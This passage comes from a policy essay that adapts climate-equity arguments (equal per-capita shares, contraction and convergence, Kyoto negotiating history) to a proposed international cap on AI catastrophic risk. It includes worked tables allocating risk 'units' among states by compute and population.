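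Sharing the benefits equally doesn't require equal permits either. Suppose the whole allowance for a decade is worth $4 trillion. An international body could auction it and pay each person about $490. If states instead received equal per-capita shares and sold them for the same total, the average payment would be the same. But states could also refuse to sell, a power that people waiting for an auction payment would not have. Anyone who prefers permits to payments has to explain why each state's power to refuse should depend on its population.

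### Different needs and other goods

People need different amounts of emissions, so Caney rejects the argument that equal needs justify equal emission rights. Some people live in cold places, some depend on electrical medical equipment, and some have disabilities that make transport more important. Agarwal and Narain recognised part of the problem when they distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor, such as methane from a subsistence farmer's rice fields, from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. The usual reply is that permits are a poor tool for meeting special needs, since no regulator knows how much good an extra tonne would do each person. It is simpler to divide permits equally, let people trade them, and use money to help those who need more.

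Nobody needs permission to create catastrophic AI risk in order to survive. A country with too few doctors may need AI that can diagnose disease, but it does not need to train the model on its own territory. Caney makes the same distinction for energy, arguing that rich countries could supply solar panels or help build a dam without handing over emission permits. They could also supply access to AI models. Greater need would then be a reason to give a country more access, whatever its share of the allowance.

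Caney's main objection is that emissions should not have a distribution rule of their own. Caney favours equality, but thinks it should apply to each person's total package of goods, within limits set by essentials such as food and health. Someone with fewer emission permits could have more of something else. Caney adds that humanity might own other resources in common besides the atmosphere, such as minerals on the deep seabed, fish, the resources of Antarctica, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Common ownership would then entitle each person to an equal share of the value of all these resources together, so some people might get more emission permits and others more of the other resources.

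Some goods do seem to require equal division, regardless of what else people have. A citizen with more money, for example, should not have fewer votes. Caney explains that equal votes express people's equal status as citizens, and thinks emission permits are more like holidays or meals in good restaurants. Permission to endanger all of humanity looks closer to a vote than a restaurant meal does. But if this is why everyone should have an equal share, trading is hard to justify, because democracies do not let people sell their votes. If shares are mainly a source of money, trading is fine, but Caney's objection applies again. The philosophers John Broome and Andrew Williams pointed out to Caney that handing out a whole carbon budget as tradable permits would in effect be handing out money, and there is no obvious reason to do that without considering what people already have.

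The comparison with votes works better for deciding the size of the total allowance than for dividing it. A person in Kenya and a person in California would both die in an extinction, so both should have a say in how large a risk the world accepts. Someone could hold this view and still want to auction the allowance, or divide the proceeds according to need.

Defenders of equal shares can accept that emissions are only one part of justice and still argue that negotiators should settle one issue at a time. Caney doubts that settling issues separately makes agreement easier. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs partly because the deal also included money, substitute technologies and the threat of trade restrictions. An AI agreement could similarly offer a poor country a smaller share of the allowance along with cheap access to medical models, and the country might reasonably prefer that to an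 equal share alone.

### Forests, soils and safety research

Megan Blomfield objects in the University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources* that carbon dioxide is absorbed by oceans, soils and plants, not by the atmosphere, and that most of the soils and plants lie inside national borders. Brazil could therefore ask for a larger allowance because it has the Amazon rainforest. International law would probably support this claim, and Brazil gives up farmland and other opportunities when it preserves the forest. Agarwal and Narain had conceded much of this in 1991. Ideally, they wrote, each nation's accounts should first include its own forests, other vegetation and soils, and only then its fair share of the oceans and the air.

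Mathie tries to defend equal shares against the objection. People may be attached to a forest, but other countries' use of its capacity to absorb carbon does not take the trees away. The forest will absorb foreign carbon in any case, because no country can direct its emissions to its own trees. Soil, which holds more carbon than plants and the atmosphere combined, can extend eight metres down, and it is hard to believe that a community is strongly attached to all of it. Personal attachments also match national borders poorly. In Mathie's example, a Hungarian who has spent 30 years volunteering in the Peruvian Amazon may have a closer bond with the rainforest than someone who grew up in São Paulo.

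These replies also call into question national ownership of other natural resources. If Brazil's forest belongs partly to everyone, Blomfield asks, why should Britain own the shale gas beneath it or Iceland its geothermal heat? A government that wanted equal shares of the atmosphere but full ownership of its oil would need to explain why it treats the two differently.

AI risk has no natural sinks, so no state can claim a larger allowance for one, as Brazil can for its forests. The closest counterpart is a state that pays for safety research that makes other countries' models safer. Its claim to a reward might even be stronger than Brazil's, since it reduced the total danger deliberately. An equal per-capita rule would give it nothing extra. Other states could add to its allowance, but this would reward safety work with permission to create danger. A cash payment would avoid that problem.

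### Large populations and poor people

Population is a crude guide to poverty, because some rich countries have many people and some poor countries have few. For example, Agarwal and Narain's method removed India and China from the list of the largest net emitters, but it raised Brazil's figure from 610 to 1,017 million tonnes of carbon equivalent and put Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire and Laos among the top fifteen. These countries had small populations relative to the emissions the World Resources Institute attributed to them. If the purpose is to help the poor, a payment based on income would reach them more accurately.

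A share issued to a state may also never benefit the people whose claims justify it. A government could count 50 million poor citizens to obtain a larger share, sell it, and spend the money on its army. The premise that people have equal claims would then have secured equal shares per citizen only for governments. The rule could require governments to pass on the money, but this requirement would have to be added, because counting people does not ensure that they benefit.

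Equal permits can also hide unequal burdens. A climate treaty helps a low-lying country far more than a cold one, and it costs more in places that burn a lot of coal. This objection is weaker for AI, because protection from extinction is worth roughly as much to one person as to another, wherever they live. The costs would still differ greatly, since American developers in the earlier example need 71 more units than their country would receive. One reply is that the developers would be paying for a danger they create, though Americans who own no AI shares might also pay through higher prices or lower tax revenue.

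Another objection is that governments would encourage population growth to increase their share. The incentive looks small. If the allowance is worth $4 trillion per decade, an extra citizen brings in about $49 a year, far less than a year's schooling costs in most countries. The usual remedy is to base shares on population in a fixed year. This removes the incentive but weakens the principle of equal claims. If a country's population doubled after that year, each of its people would have half the original share, while people in a shrinking country would have more.

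### Debts from the past

Climate negotiators argue about old emissions because much of the carbon is still in the air. Agarwal and Narain cite a calculation that the industrialised countries had already used up their entire quota to 2100 or would do so by 1997. Caney distinguishes three ways that supporters of equal shares treat past emissions. Some ignore them. Some give past heavy emitters smaller shares from now on, so that totals become equal over time. Others favour contraction and convergence, which starts heavy emitters with larger shares.

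Most AI risks, by contrast, end once people have survived them, so the United States would have no accumulated risk to subtract from its share. A catastrophe that did not happen has no victims, whereas a harm can have victims even if nobody can detect it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes a chemical that raises the lung cancer rate among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. No study could distinguish the five extra cases from chance, but five more people would have cancer.

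Past developers may still owe something. They exposed billions of people to danger without asking them, and in some cases made a lot of money doing it. They also left behind published methods, freely available models and a competitive race, all of which can make later development more dangerous. They have less excuse for ignorance than the factory owners of 1850, since the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. And most of the people responsible are still alive, so the debt would not have to fall on their descendants.

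These are grounds for payments from particular companies, or for stricter duties on them. They do not provide a number to subtract from a national share, whereas tonnes of past carbon emissions might. The case for a large Indian share would have to rest almost entirely on the claims of people living there now, rather than on how little AI India built in the past.

### Hansson's test for imposing risk

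A right never to face any risk from other people would make ordinary life impossible. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* uses the example of driving. Most people think it is wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. The difficulty is explaining what makes the smaller risk acceptable to the pedestrian as well as the driver.

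Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless something outweighs it. Hansson holds that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test because pedestrians put up with some danger from cars but get buses, deliveries and ambulances in return. The test is stricter than adding up everyone's gains and losses, since a large profit in California cannot by itself justify exposing a farmer in Malawi who gets nothing.

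Tradable equal shares would improve on present arrangements by this standard. Developers now endanger people in Malawi without paying them, but under the scheme Malawi would own shares that developers need. Whether the farmer would benefit depends on the amounts. A payment of $490 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death values the farmer's life at $490,000. American regulators use roughly $13 million when they decide how much to spend on preventing a death. At that rate, each person would be due $13,000, and the world total would be about $107 trillion, close to a year of global economic output. Economists would normally use a lower figure for poorer people, but valuing a Malawian's life at less would fit badly with the premise that everyone counts equally.

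The benefits could include saved lives as well as money. Roughly 600 million people die in an ordinary decade. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to about 8 million deaths on average, so AI medicine that prevented one in 75 ordinary deaths would save as many lives. The farmer would benefit only if the medicine reached Malawi. The comparison also assumes that the true risk matches the allowance. Hansson points out that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. If the true risk were 1 in 100, the medicine would have to prevent more than one in eight ordinary deaths.

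So equal shares are neither necessary nor sufficient to pass the test. They would fail if governments kept the money, or if the allowance permitted so much risk that no likely payment could make up for it. An auction with equal payments and wide access to AI could pass without giving any state a permit. Under either arrangement, people not yet born would be the hardest to include, because a sale in 2030 would pay only those alive at the time, while extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later.

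## How national shares would be calculated and phased in

If states divided the allowance equally per person from the first day, the United States would receive about 4 per cent of it while hosting about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute. No American government is likely to sign such a treaty. Climate campaigners had the same problem in the 1990s. Aubrey Meyer, who co-founded the Global Commons Institute in 1990, proposed a solution called contraction and convergence.

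The Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence* defines a process in which governments would first agree on a safe concentration of greenhouse gases and calculate how much the world could emit while staying within it. They would then divide this shrinking total into national entitlements, which would move in a straight line to equal amounts per person. The institute left the date of convergence to negotiators, but suggested finishing between 2020 and 2050, or about a third of the way through a hundred-year budget. States could trade their entitlements and would revise the plan as the science improved. Several governments raised the idea in the UN climate talks, but no binding treaty included it.

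### The formula

In year t, state i receives:

share_i(t) = C(t) × [(1 − w(t)) × g_i + w(t) × p_i]

Here C(t) is the world's total allowance for the year, g_i is the state's fraction of the world's activity at the start, and p_i is its fraction of the world's population. The weight w(t) rises from 0 (pure grandfathering) to 1 (the equal per-capita rule). If convergence takes ten years, w rises by 0.1 a year.

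The fractions g_i and the fractions p_i each add up to 1 across all states, so the national shares always add up to C(t). Negotiators can therefore argue about the convergence date without loosening the global limit.

*Convergence formula*, a help page for an interactive climate model, reaches the same result one year at a time. With ten years to go, each state closes a tenth of the gap between its current share and its share of population. The next year it closes a ninth of the remaining gap, then an eighth, and so on until it closes the whole gap in the last year. Each state's share changes in a straight line if populations stay constant, and otherwise adjusts each year to the new population figures.

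The same page also has a curved version, because the straight line gives some countries a sharp change of direction in the first year. Each year a state closes a fraction e^(q(t − 1)) of the remaining gap, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 in the convergence year, and q is 6 by default. Over a ten-year transition, states would close only about 6 per cent of the gap in the first five years, compared with half under the linear rule. This would give frontier developers more time to adapt, but India would have to accept a promise of shares that mostly arrive late, when the United States would have the strongest reason to withdraw.

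### Population and compute by country

The population figures in the table come from Worldometer, except those for the European Union and Africa. *Where in the EU is the population growing the most?* (Thomas, 2026) reports 452 million people in the EU, and JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, puts Africa's population at about 1.5 billion.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and figures for Chinese production that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5 per cent. The compute figures for India and Africa are assumptions.

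| | Population, 2026 | Share of world population | Share of AI compute | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 million | 4% | 72% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
| China | 1,413 million | 17% | 10% | DeepSeek and others, close to the frontier |
| India | 1,477 million | 18% | 1% (assumed) | None |
| European Union | 452 million | 5% | 5% | None (Mistral is the nearest) |
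| Africa | 1,500 million | 18% | 0% (assumed) | None |
| Rest of the world | 3,100 million | 38% | 12% | None |

The American share has barely changed since 2025, when *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues) put it at about 75 per cent, with China at 15 per cent and the EU at 5 per cent. China's apparent decline may be due to a difference in method, since the 2025 figures came from a database of large computing clusters.

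No direct estimate for India or Africa seems to exist. The World Bank's *Compute* reports that lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, had 5 per cent of the capacity of shared commercial data centres in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent. Much of that capacity is not used for AI, so the assumed figures of 1 per cent for India and 0 per cent for Africa are plausible.

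Population is much easier to settle than compute. A treaty could name a dataset, such as the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, and an error of 1 per cent in India's population would change its fraction of the world total by less than 0.2 percentage points. China's fraction of compute depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031 puts it at 11.5 per cent measured by the electrical power of data centres, but only about 5 per cent measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

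Smuggling makes the count harder still. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Under grandfathering, China would have a reason to declare these chips, because hidden chips would not count toward its starting allowance. But declaring them would mean admitting that companies had evaded American export controls.

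Negotiators would also have to decide which computing to count. Using data up to August 2026, Poleg shows that the United States and China have nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. If only that compute counted, every other state would start with almost nothing, but counting all computing would credit the United States for data centres that serve foreign customers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not show who uses it, and the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports. Those data centres would increase the American share at first but later increase the American deficit, because the United States would need allowance for work it does for people in other countries.

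The choice of starting year could speed up the race. If companies expected a treaty to grandfather the compute they had in 2028, they would have reason to build as much as possible before then. Using a past year would avoid this, but the data would soon be out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the total two years ago was about a tenth of today's.

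These disputes matter less as w rises, because the formula gives less weight to past activity. With an allowance of 100 units, counting China's share of compute as 11.5 per cent rather than 5 per cent gives it 6.5 more units in the first year, but makes no difference once shares have converged.

### A worked example

Suppose AI developers currently create a 0.1 per cent risk of global catastrophe a year, and states agree on an allowance that starts at that level and falls in a straight line to 0.05 per cent a year after ten years. If one unit is a risk of 0.001 per cent a year, the total falls from 100 units to 75 after five years and 50 after ten. Over the decade, the permitted risk adds up to about 0.75 per cent. This is generous, at seven and a half times a limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade.

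Compute is the initial proxy for risk, so American developers are counted as creating 72 of the 100 units. Convergence also takes ten years. At the midpoint, w is 0.5, so the American shares of risk (0.72) and world population (0.04) count equally. The United States then receives 75 × (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.04), or 28.5 of the 75 units available worldwide.

The balances in the table assume that developers everywhere reduce their risk at the same rate as the total falls. American developers, for example, create 54 units at the midpoint and 36 at the end. At the start, no state has a surplus or a deficit, because each state's share equals the risk its developers create.

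| Units a year | Share at start | Share at midpoint | Share at end | Balance at midpoint | Balance at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 28.5 | 2 | −25.5 | −34 |
| China | 10 | 10.1 | 8.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| India | 1 | 7.1 | 9 | +6.4 | +8.5 |
| European Union | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 6.8 | 9 | +6.8 | +9 |
| Rest of the world | 12 | 18.8 | 19 | +9.8 | +13 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

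By the end of the phase-in, the United States would need every spare unit in the world, even after its developers had halved their risk. China's share would hardly change for most of the decade, because its fraction of the global allowance would grow roughly as fast as the allowance shrank. The EU's fraction of the world's compute is about the same as its fraction of the world's population, so it would neither buy nor sell units.

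If developers made no cuts, the American deficit at the end would be 70 units. China would be short by 1.5 units and the EU by 2.5, while the other states would have only 24 spare units between them. Trading could cover about a third of the combined deficit, and the remaining excess risk would have to be eliminated.

Compute serves as a proxy here only for dividing up the initial risk. Europe 2031 projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to around 370 by 2031, with regional shares changing only modestly. If this growth happened during the first half of the example, each gigawatt would have to create about a sixteenth as much risk as it did at the start to keep the world within 75 units. If risk instead grew in proportion to compute, the deficits would be far larger than the table shows.

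### What the convergence date is worth

The next table shows each state's total units over the decade for four convergence dates. The global total is 750 units in every case.

| Units over ten years | Equal shares at once | Convergence in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 186 | 313 | 427 |
| China | 128 | 111 | 98 | 87 |
| India | 135 | 96 | 64 | 36 |
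| European Union | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Africa | 135 | 94 | 60 | 30 |
| Rest of the world | 285 | 225 | 177 | 133 |

Moving the date from year ten to year five would take about 128 units from the United States. India would gain 32 of them, Africa 34, China 13 and the rest of the world 49. Their value in money depends on the price of a unit, which would probably rise as the total shrank. Surplus states miss out mainly on the early years, when units are cheaper, so counting units overstates what they lose from a late date.

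In the climate debate, the Global Commons Institute proposed fast convergence as an alternative to arguing about past emissions. Poor countries would receive valuable entitlements sooner, and rich countries would not have to accept a formal debt. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the UN's climate science panel, made the same suggestion in 2009. The argument is weaker for AI because there is no comparable stock of past risk, so an early convergence date would have to be justified by what developers owe people now.

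A faster contraction also calls for a faster convergence. Adair Turner, then chair of the British government's climate committee, agreed with this when MPs put it to him in 2009. In the example, China's fraction rises from 10 to 17 per cent over ten years. It gains 7 per cent of its starting fraction each year, while the total falls each year by 5 per cent of its starting level, so China's share grows at first. If convergence took 20 years, the yearly gain would be only 3.5 per cent, and China's share would start shrinking immediately. China would have to make cuts throughout the decade, even though it was supposed to benefit from the transition.

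The LessWrong reviewer of Plan A noted in July 2026 that a per-capita cap on robots would cut China's lead, and that the United States would resist caps based on existing numbers (grandfathering). American interests are reversed for compute, where the United States has the large head start. American negotiators might end up defending grandfathering for chips while opposing it for robots.

The reviewer could see no "Schelling point" between the two powers, meaning a solution obvious enough that each side would expect the other to choose it. Contraction and convergence does not provide one either. Immediate equality and permanent grandfathering both stand out, but a convergence date of 2037 is no more natural than 2036 or 2041. Still, the approach reduces much of the disagreement to a single number, and negotiators can compromise more easily on a number than on a principle. They would still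 have to agree on what to count. The reviewer expected important disputes over the definition of a robot and suggested leaving the robot cap out of the main deal for a year or two.

### Variants of the formula

The Global Commons Institute suggested that negotiators fix population at an agreed base year. Over a ten-year transition, this would make a large difference in a few countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is growing by 3.2 per cent a year, according to Worldometer, while Japan is shrinking by 0.55 per cent. At those rates, a fixed national share would provide 27 per cent less per Congolese person after ten years and 6 per cent more per Japanese person. *Convergence formula* warns that with frozen populations, allowances per person are not quite equal in the convergence year and diverge afterwards.

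Another variant equalises the total that each person receives over the whole period, so a state that starts with more must later accept less than an equal share. On the figures above, the United States would be entitled to 30 units for the decade, which it would use up in five months at its starting rate of 72 a year. If it instead received 313 units under a ten-year convergence, it would have to give back 283. Even if it surrendered its full share of 2 units every year, doing so would take more than 140 years. A country so far above its share could not practically combine equal cumulative shares with a gradual transition unless it bought units from other states.

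Cumulative shares also suit carbon better than AI, because most past AI risk no longer threatens anyone. The remaining advantage is the money the United States made or saved by holding more units in the early years, and a payment could settle that without changing later shares.

Income could also replace population as the basis. Greenhouse Development Rights, a rival plan described in a World Bank summary that the Global Commons Institute reprints, sets each country's obligations according to its people's income and emissions above a threshold. An AI version would divide the cost of reducing risk instead of the permission to create it. A poor country would owe little but would have no units to sell or withhold.

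### Projects too large for one state's share

Carbon permits cover emissions that can be adjusted in small amounts, since a power station can burn a little more or less coal each month, but a frontier AI project has a minimum size. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people in a country will use it. They project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, and argue that no mid-sized economy could sustain a frontier programme alone without something close to a wartime economy.

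Risk may have a minimum size too. Suppose a frontier project creates 5 units of risk a year, and half a project is useless. At the end of the example, only India (9 units) and China (8.5 units) could each cover one project from their own share. The United States would have 2 units. The combined shares of Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, the next three countries by population, would fall just short of 5 units. The global allowance would cover ten such projects.

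Some existing companies are larger than this. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition* that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. With compute as the proxy, Google would create 25 units at the start and, after halving its risk, 12.5 at the end, more than any state's share. But Google could divide its work among several states, and much of its computing may have little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI notes that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top frontier labs, though they may capture a much larger share within a few years.

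Pooling allowances would help with projects that cannot be split. The Global Commons Institute wanted regions, such as the European Union and the African Union, to do most of the negotiating and then divide their totals among their members. Africa's 9 units would cover a 5-unit project if African governments agreed on where to put it and who would benefit. The partnership of mid-sized economies that Abecassis and colleagues propose for sharing computing power and researchers could also pool allowances. Because shares would depend on population, the EU and Japan together would hold little more than 3 units and would still need a partner such as India.

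Buying the missing units could be difficult. A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's people would have 0.05 units at the end of the phase-in, so an American developer that needed 3 more units would have to buy from 60 countries of that size, or from one large seller such as India. The last seller needed to reach the total could demand far more than the others. A clearing house that collected small shares and sold them in blocks would remove most of this problem, but governments that joined would give up some control over who used their units.

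Pooling fails if a single project exceeds the allowance for the whole world. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative figure of about 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. At that rate, a single developer would exceed the first year's limit of 0.1 per cent in about three days. Whether states divided the allowance by population, by past activity or by auction, they would have to raise the limit or do without frontier development until somebody could show that it was far safer.

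## Why equal per-person rights never entered a binding climate treaty

Governments could have adopted an equal per-capita rule as early as 1992, when they negotiated the Framework Convention on Climate Change (United Nations, 1992). In its preamble, they noted that rich countries had produced most past and current emissions and that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low. They added that developing countries' share of global emissions would grow to meet their needs, but they didn't say how large it should become.

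The rest of the convention has no formula either. Governments committed to keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level but didn't specify that level, so there was no total to divide. They also promised to act "on the basis of equity", but Claussen and McNeilly (1998) point out in *Equity & Global Climate Change* that the negotiators never clearly defined equity between countries. The only figure was a voluntary goal for rich countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000. In effect this was grandfathering, since countries that had emitted more in 1990 could go on emitting more.

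### Byrd-Hagel and Kyoto

In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate stronger limits on rich countries' emissions and exempted developing countries from new commitments. American senators objected to the exemption. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution, opposed any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 senators in favour, none against and five not voting. The resolution had no legal force, but presidents could hardly ignore it, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty.

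The senators did not mention per-person shares. A worldwide cap with equal shares would have met their first condition, because China and India would have had limits too, so *Support Grows For Equity-Based Global Warming Plan* (Meyer and Weir, 2006) counts the resolution as a help to contraction and convergence. But such a cap would probably have failed the second condition, because the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly five times the world average, and the United States would have had to cut emissions or pay for the difference.

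The demands for per-person shares came from developing countries. Meyer and Weir quote a statement from around 1995 in which the Indian government warned that tradable quotas could make matters worse unless governments also planned for consumption per person to converge worldwide. They also report that the African Group, which negotiates for African governments, proposed contraction and convergence in August 1997. Meyer devised that plan and campaigned for it, so he is not a neutral source, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's independent record of the Kyoto conference that December, *UNFCCC COP 3* (1997), confirms part of the account. It reports that Zimbabwe's Chen Chimutengwende opened the conference by calling for a fair way to apportion emission limits, a global path for reducing emissions, and an equitable level for future emissions.

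The argument became most intense over emissions trading, which the United States and several other rich countries wanted. The G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, had asked for the entire article on it to be deleted. According to *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), they objected that trading was complex, implied the creation of "emission rights", and would turn a duty to cut emissions into a commercial transaction. Negotiators postponed the subject for days and reached it at about 3.30 a.m. on the last night, when delegates made some 50 interventions.

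India asked for rules on the "equitable allocation of initial entitlements" before any trading began. Uganda, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Zimbabwe, Zambia, Iran and Colombia supported it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Zimbabwe, not the African Group, also proposed a global ceiling on entitlements, based on contraction and convergence. China called equitable rules a matter of human rights. The American delegation strongly objected to India's wording and said it would make the system unworkable, but accepted that governments might want to return to some of these ideas later.

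Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the meeting, warned that the dispute could destroy the agreement and suspended the session. After the break he proposed a separate article that let countries with emission targets trade emissions and left later conferences to define the "relevant principles, modalities, rules and guidelines", in particular for verification, reporting and accountability. Delegates accepted the article, which dropped the words "equitable" and "entitlements" and left the word "principles" as the only basis for India's demand.

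The targets created very unequal entitlements. For most gases and countries, the allowance for 2008 to 2012 was five times the country's 1990 emissions, multiplied by a negotiated percentage. A country with a target of 8 per cent below 1990 levels received 5 × 0.92 × its 1990 emissions, whatever its population. The targets for 39 developed countries ranged from 8 per cent below 1990 levels to 10 per cent above. Claussen and McNeilly attribute the targets to bargaining and doubt that they could set a precedent for dividing limits between rich and poor countries.

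Developing countries also rejected binding limits on their emissions, which an equal per-capita rule requires. India, for example, could have sold spare permits only if it had accepted a limit. At Kyoto, New Zealand proposed that all but the poorest countries should eventually take on binding limits, provided that rich countries kept their own promises first. The G-77 and China rejected this, replying that developing countries had low emissions per person and needed to put development first, and that it was time to strengthen rich countries' commitments, not to discuss new ones for the poor. Many developing countries also opposed an article on voluntary limits, which Uganda's delegate feared would become compulsory, and Estrada deleted it for lack of consensus.

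### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol lost American support because it exempted developing countries. The Clinton administration would not send the protocol to the Senate until those countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Some officials still supported equal per-person rights after the American withdrawal. *The Pew Climate Equity Conference*, a report by EcoEquity, an advocacy group that favours such rights, describes a meeting in Washington that spring at which Denmark's environment minister, Svend Auken, said that emissions per person, or at least the rights to them, would have to converge. A South Korean official also called for a transition to equal rights.

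In 2007 India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that his country's emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries. The Global Commons Institute quotes Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, as saying in 2008 that she could not imagine emerging economies being allowed to emit more per person than industrialised ones. Both were describing a ceiling on emissions per person. India could keep Singh's promise without receiving any permits, and Merkel's ceiling would have limited China and India without obliging Germany to pay them for staying below it.

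British advisers came closer to endorsing equal entitlements. Adair Turner of the government's climate committee told MPs in February 2009 that he could not imagine a fair and workable global deal without roughly equal rights per person by mid-century. The committee had already applied this reasoning to Britain. It estimated that the acceptable level of global emissions in 2050 was a little over 2 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, and recommended that Britain cut its emissions by 80 per cent to reach about that level. Parliament wrote the target into law. This committed Britain to the outcome of convergence but gave poorer countries no emission rights to sell in the meantime.

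The German Advisory Council on Global Change, a panel of scientists, made the most complete official proposal later in 2009. It set a budget of 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2010 to 2050, which would give a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and divided it by population. Each person's share came to about 110 tonnes for the whole period. At 2008 emission rates, the United States would use up its share in 6 years, Germany in 10, China in 24 and India in 88. Countries that ran out could buy unused allowances from others. The council also calculated a version that started in 1990, in which Germany and the United States had already emitted more than their shares.

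Governments met in Copenhagen that December to agree on a successor to Kyoto. The large industrial economies had recently endorsed halving global emissions by 2050 and cutting their own by 80 per cent. Both goals appeared in drafts of the agreement, but negotiators removed them after China and India objected. The two countries may have objected because the global target, though it looked neutral, would have fixed an unequal division of emissions forty years ahead. With 1990 as the base year, the goals would have left about 2.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in rich countries and 1.1 tonnes elsewhere.

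The final Copenhagen Accord, which was not legally binding, recognised the 2°C limit but did not divide up the emissions this limit allowed. Rich countries would submit their own targets for 2020, and developing countries would submit lists of actions.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments made this approach permanent. They agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country must submit a national target and renew it every five years, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to achieve it. Governments repeated the 1992 language on equity and invited each country to explain why its target was fair. American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the clause on rich countries' targets, so that President Obama could join without a Senate vote.

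### Why equal shares failed

The best explanation is that equal shares would have been very expensive for countries whose agreement was necessary. In 1997, the United States had about 270 million people and emitted some 16 tonnes per person above the world average, or 4.3 billion tonnes in all. At $50 a tonne, permits for this excess would have cost roughly $215 billion a year, around thirty times what the country then spent on foreign aid. India would have had about 3 billion tonnes of permits to spare and China about 1.5 billion, together enough to cover the whole American excess.

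The transfers would have been much smaller with a lower carbon price or slower convergence to equal shares. Rich countries could have offered to converge by 2080 and paid very little for decades, but they never seriously tried, which is a problem for the explanation that the transfers were too large. They may have worried about the principle as well as the initial bill, since a government that accepts an equal right in 2080 would find it hard to justify making people wait until then.

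American refusal is the most visible cause, and the Kyoto record directly supports this explanation. Zimbabwe's proposal for a worldwide ceiling should have interested the American delegation if the senators' only worry had been the exemption for developing countries. But delegates could not have negotiated a new system for dividing the world's emissions in the small hours of the final night, so the claim that it was unworkable may have been partly sincere.

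American refusal can't explain what everyone else did either. Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States, and the remaining rich countries kept shares based on 1990 emissions. Europe, Japan, Canada and Russia all emitted more than the world average per person and would have had to buy allowances under an equal per-capita rule. The cost of these transfers explains their behaviour as well as it explains that of the United States.

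China's changing interest mattered later. In 1997 the average Chinese person emitted about 3 tonnes, well below the world average of 4, and China argued for equitable entitlements. Its emissions per person passed the world average around 2006 and the European Union's around 2013. Under an equal annual share, China would have gone from selling allowances to buying them within a decade of Kyoto, so the rule lost its most powerful potential supporter. Today India and Africa would receive most of the money, and China would help pay it.

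Cumulative shares suited China better, because most of its emissions were recent. In 2009, Chinese researchers published calculations of cumulative shares that counted emissions from 1900. Disputes over past emissions therefore split the supporters of equal shares. Little evidence suggests that this split caused the defeat at Kyoto. Brazil had proposed targets based on historical responsibility, but the argument on the last night was about whether to mention equitable entitlements at all.

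The move to self-chosen pledges came last and is better seen as a result of the earlier failures than as their cause, because governments had already declined to adopt a per-capita formula in 1992 and 1997. After Copenhagen, though, the pledge system left no place for such a formula, since it had no shared budget to divide.

Posner and Sunstein (2008), in *Justice and Climate Change*, consider how a worldwide carbon market should allocate permits. They think a per-capita rule would be fairer than grandfathering because it would do more for poor people. But they warn that insisting on it could make agreement impossible, which might be disastrous for the countries most vulnerable to climate change. They would prefer to give aid directly to poor nations or poor people. By contrast, John Prescott, a former British deputy prime minister who had helped negotiate Kyoto, argued that only contraction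 and convergence could bring every country into an agreement.

Events have supported Posner and Sunstein on participation, since nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement once there was no allocation to fight over. But the agreement achieved this by leaving total emissions uncontrolled. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if governments fully carried out their pledges. The agreement therefore doesn't show that dropping equal shares would be enough to get countries to accept a binding cap.

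### Per-capita budgets in court

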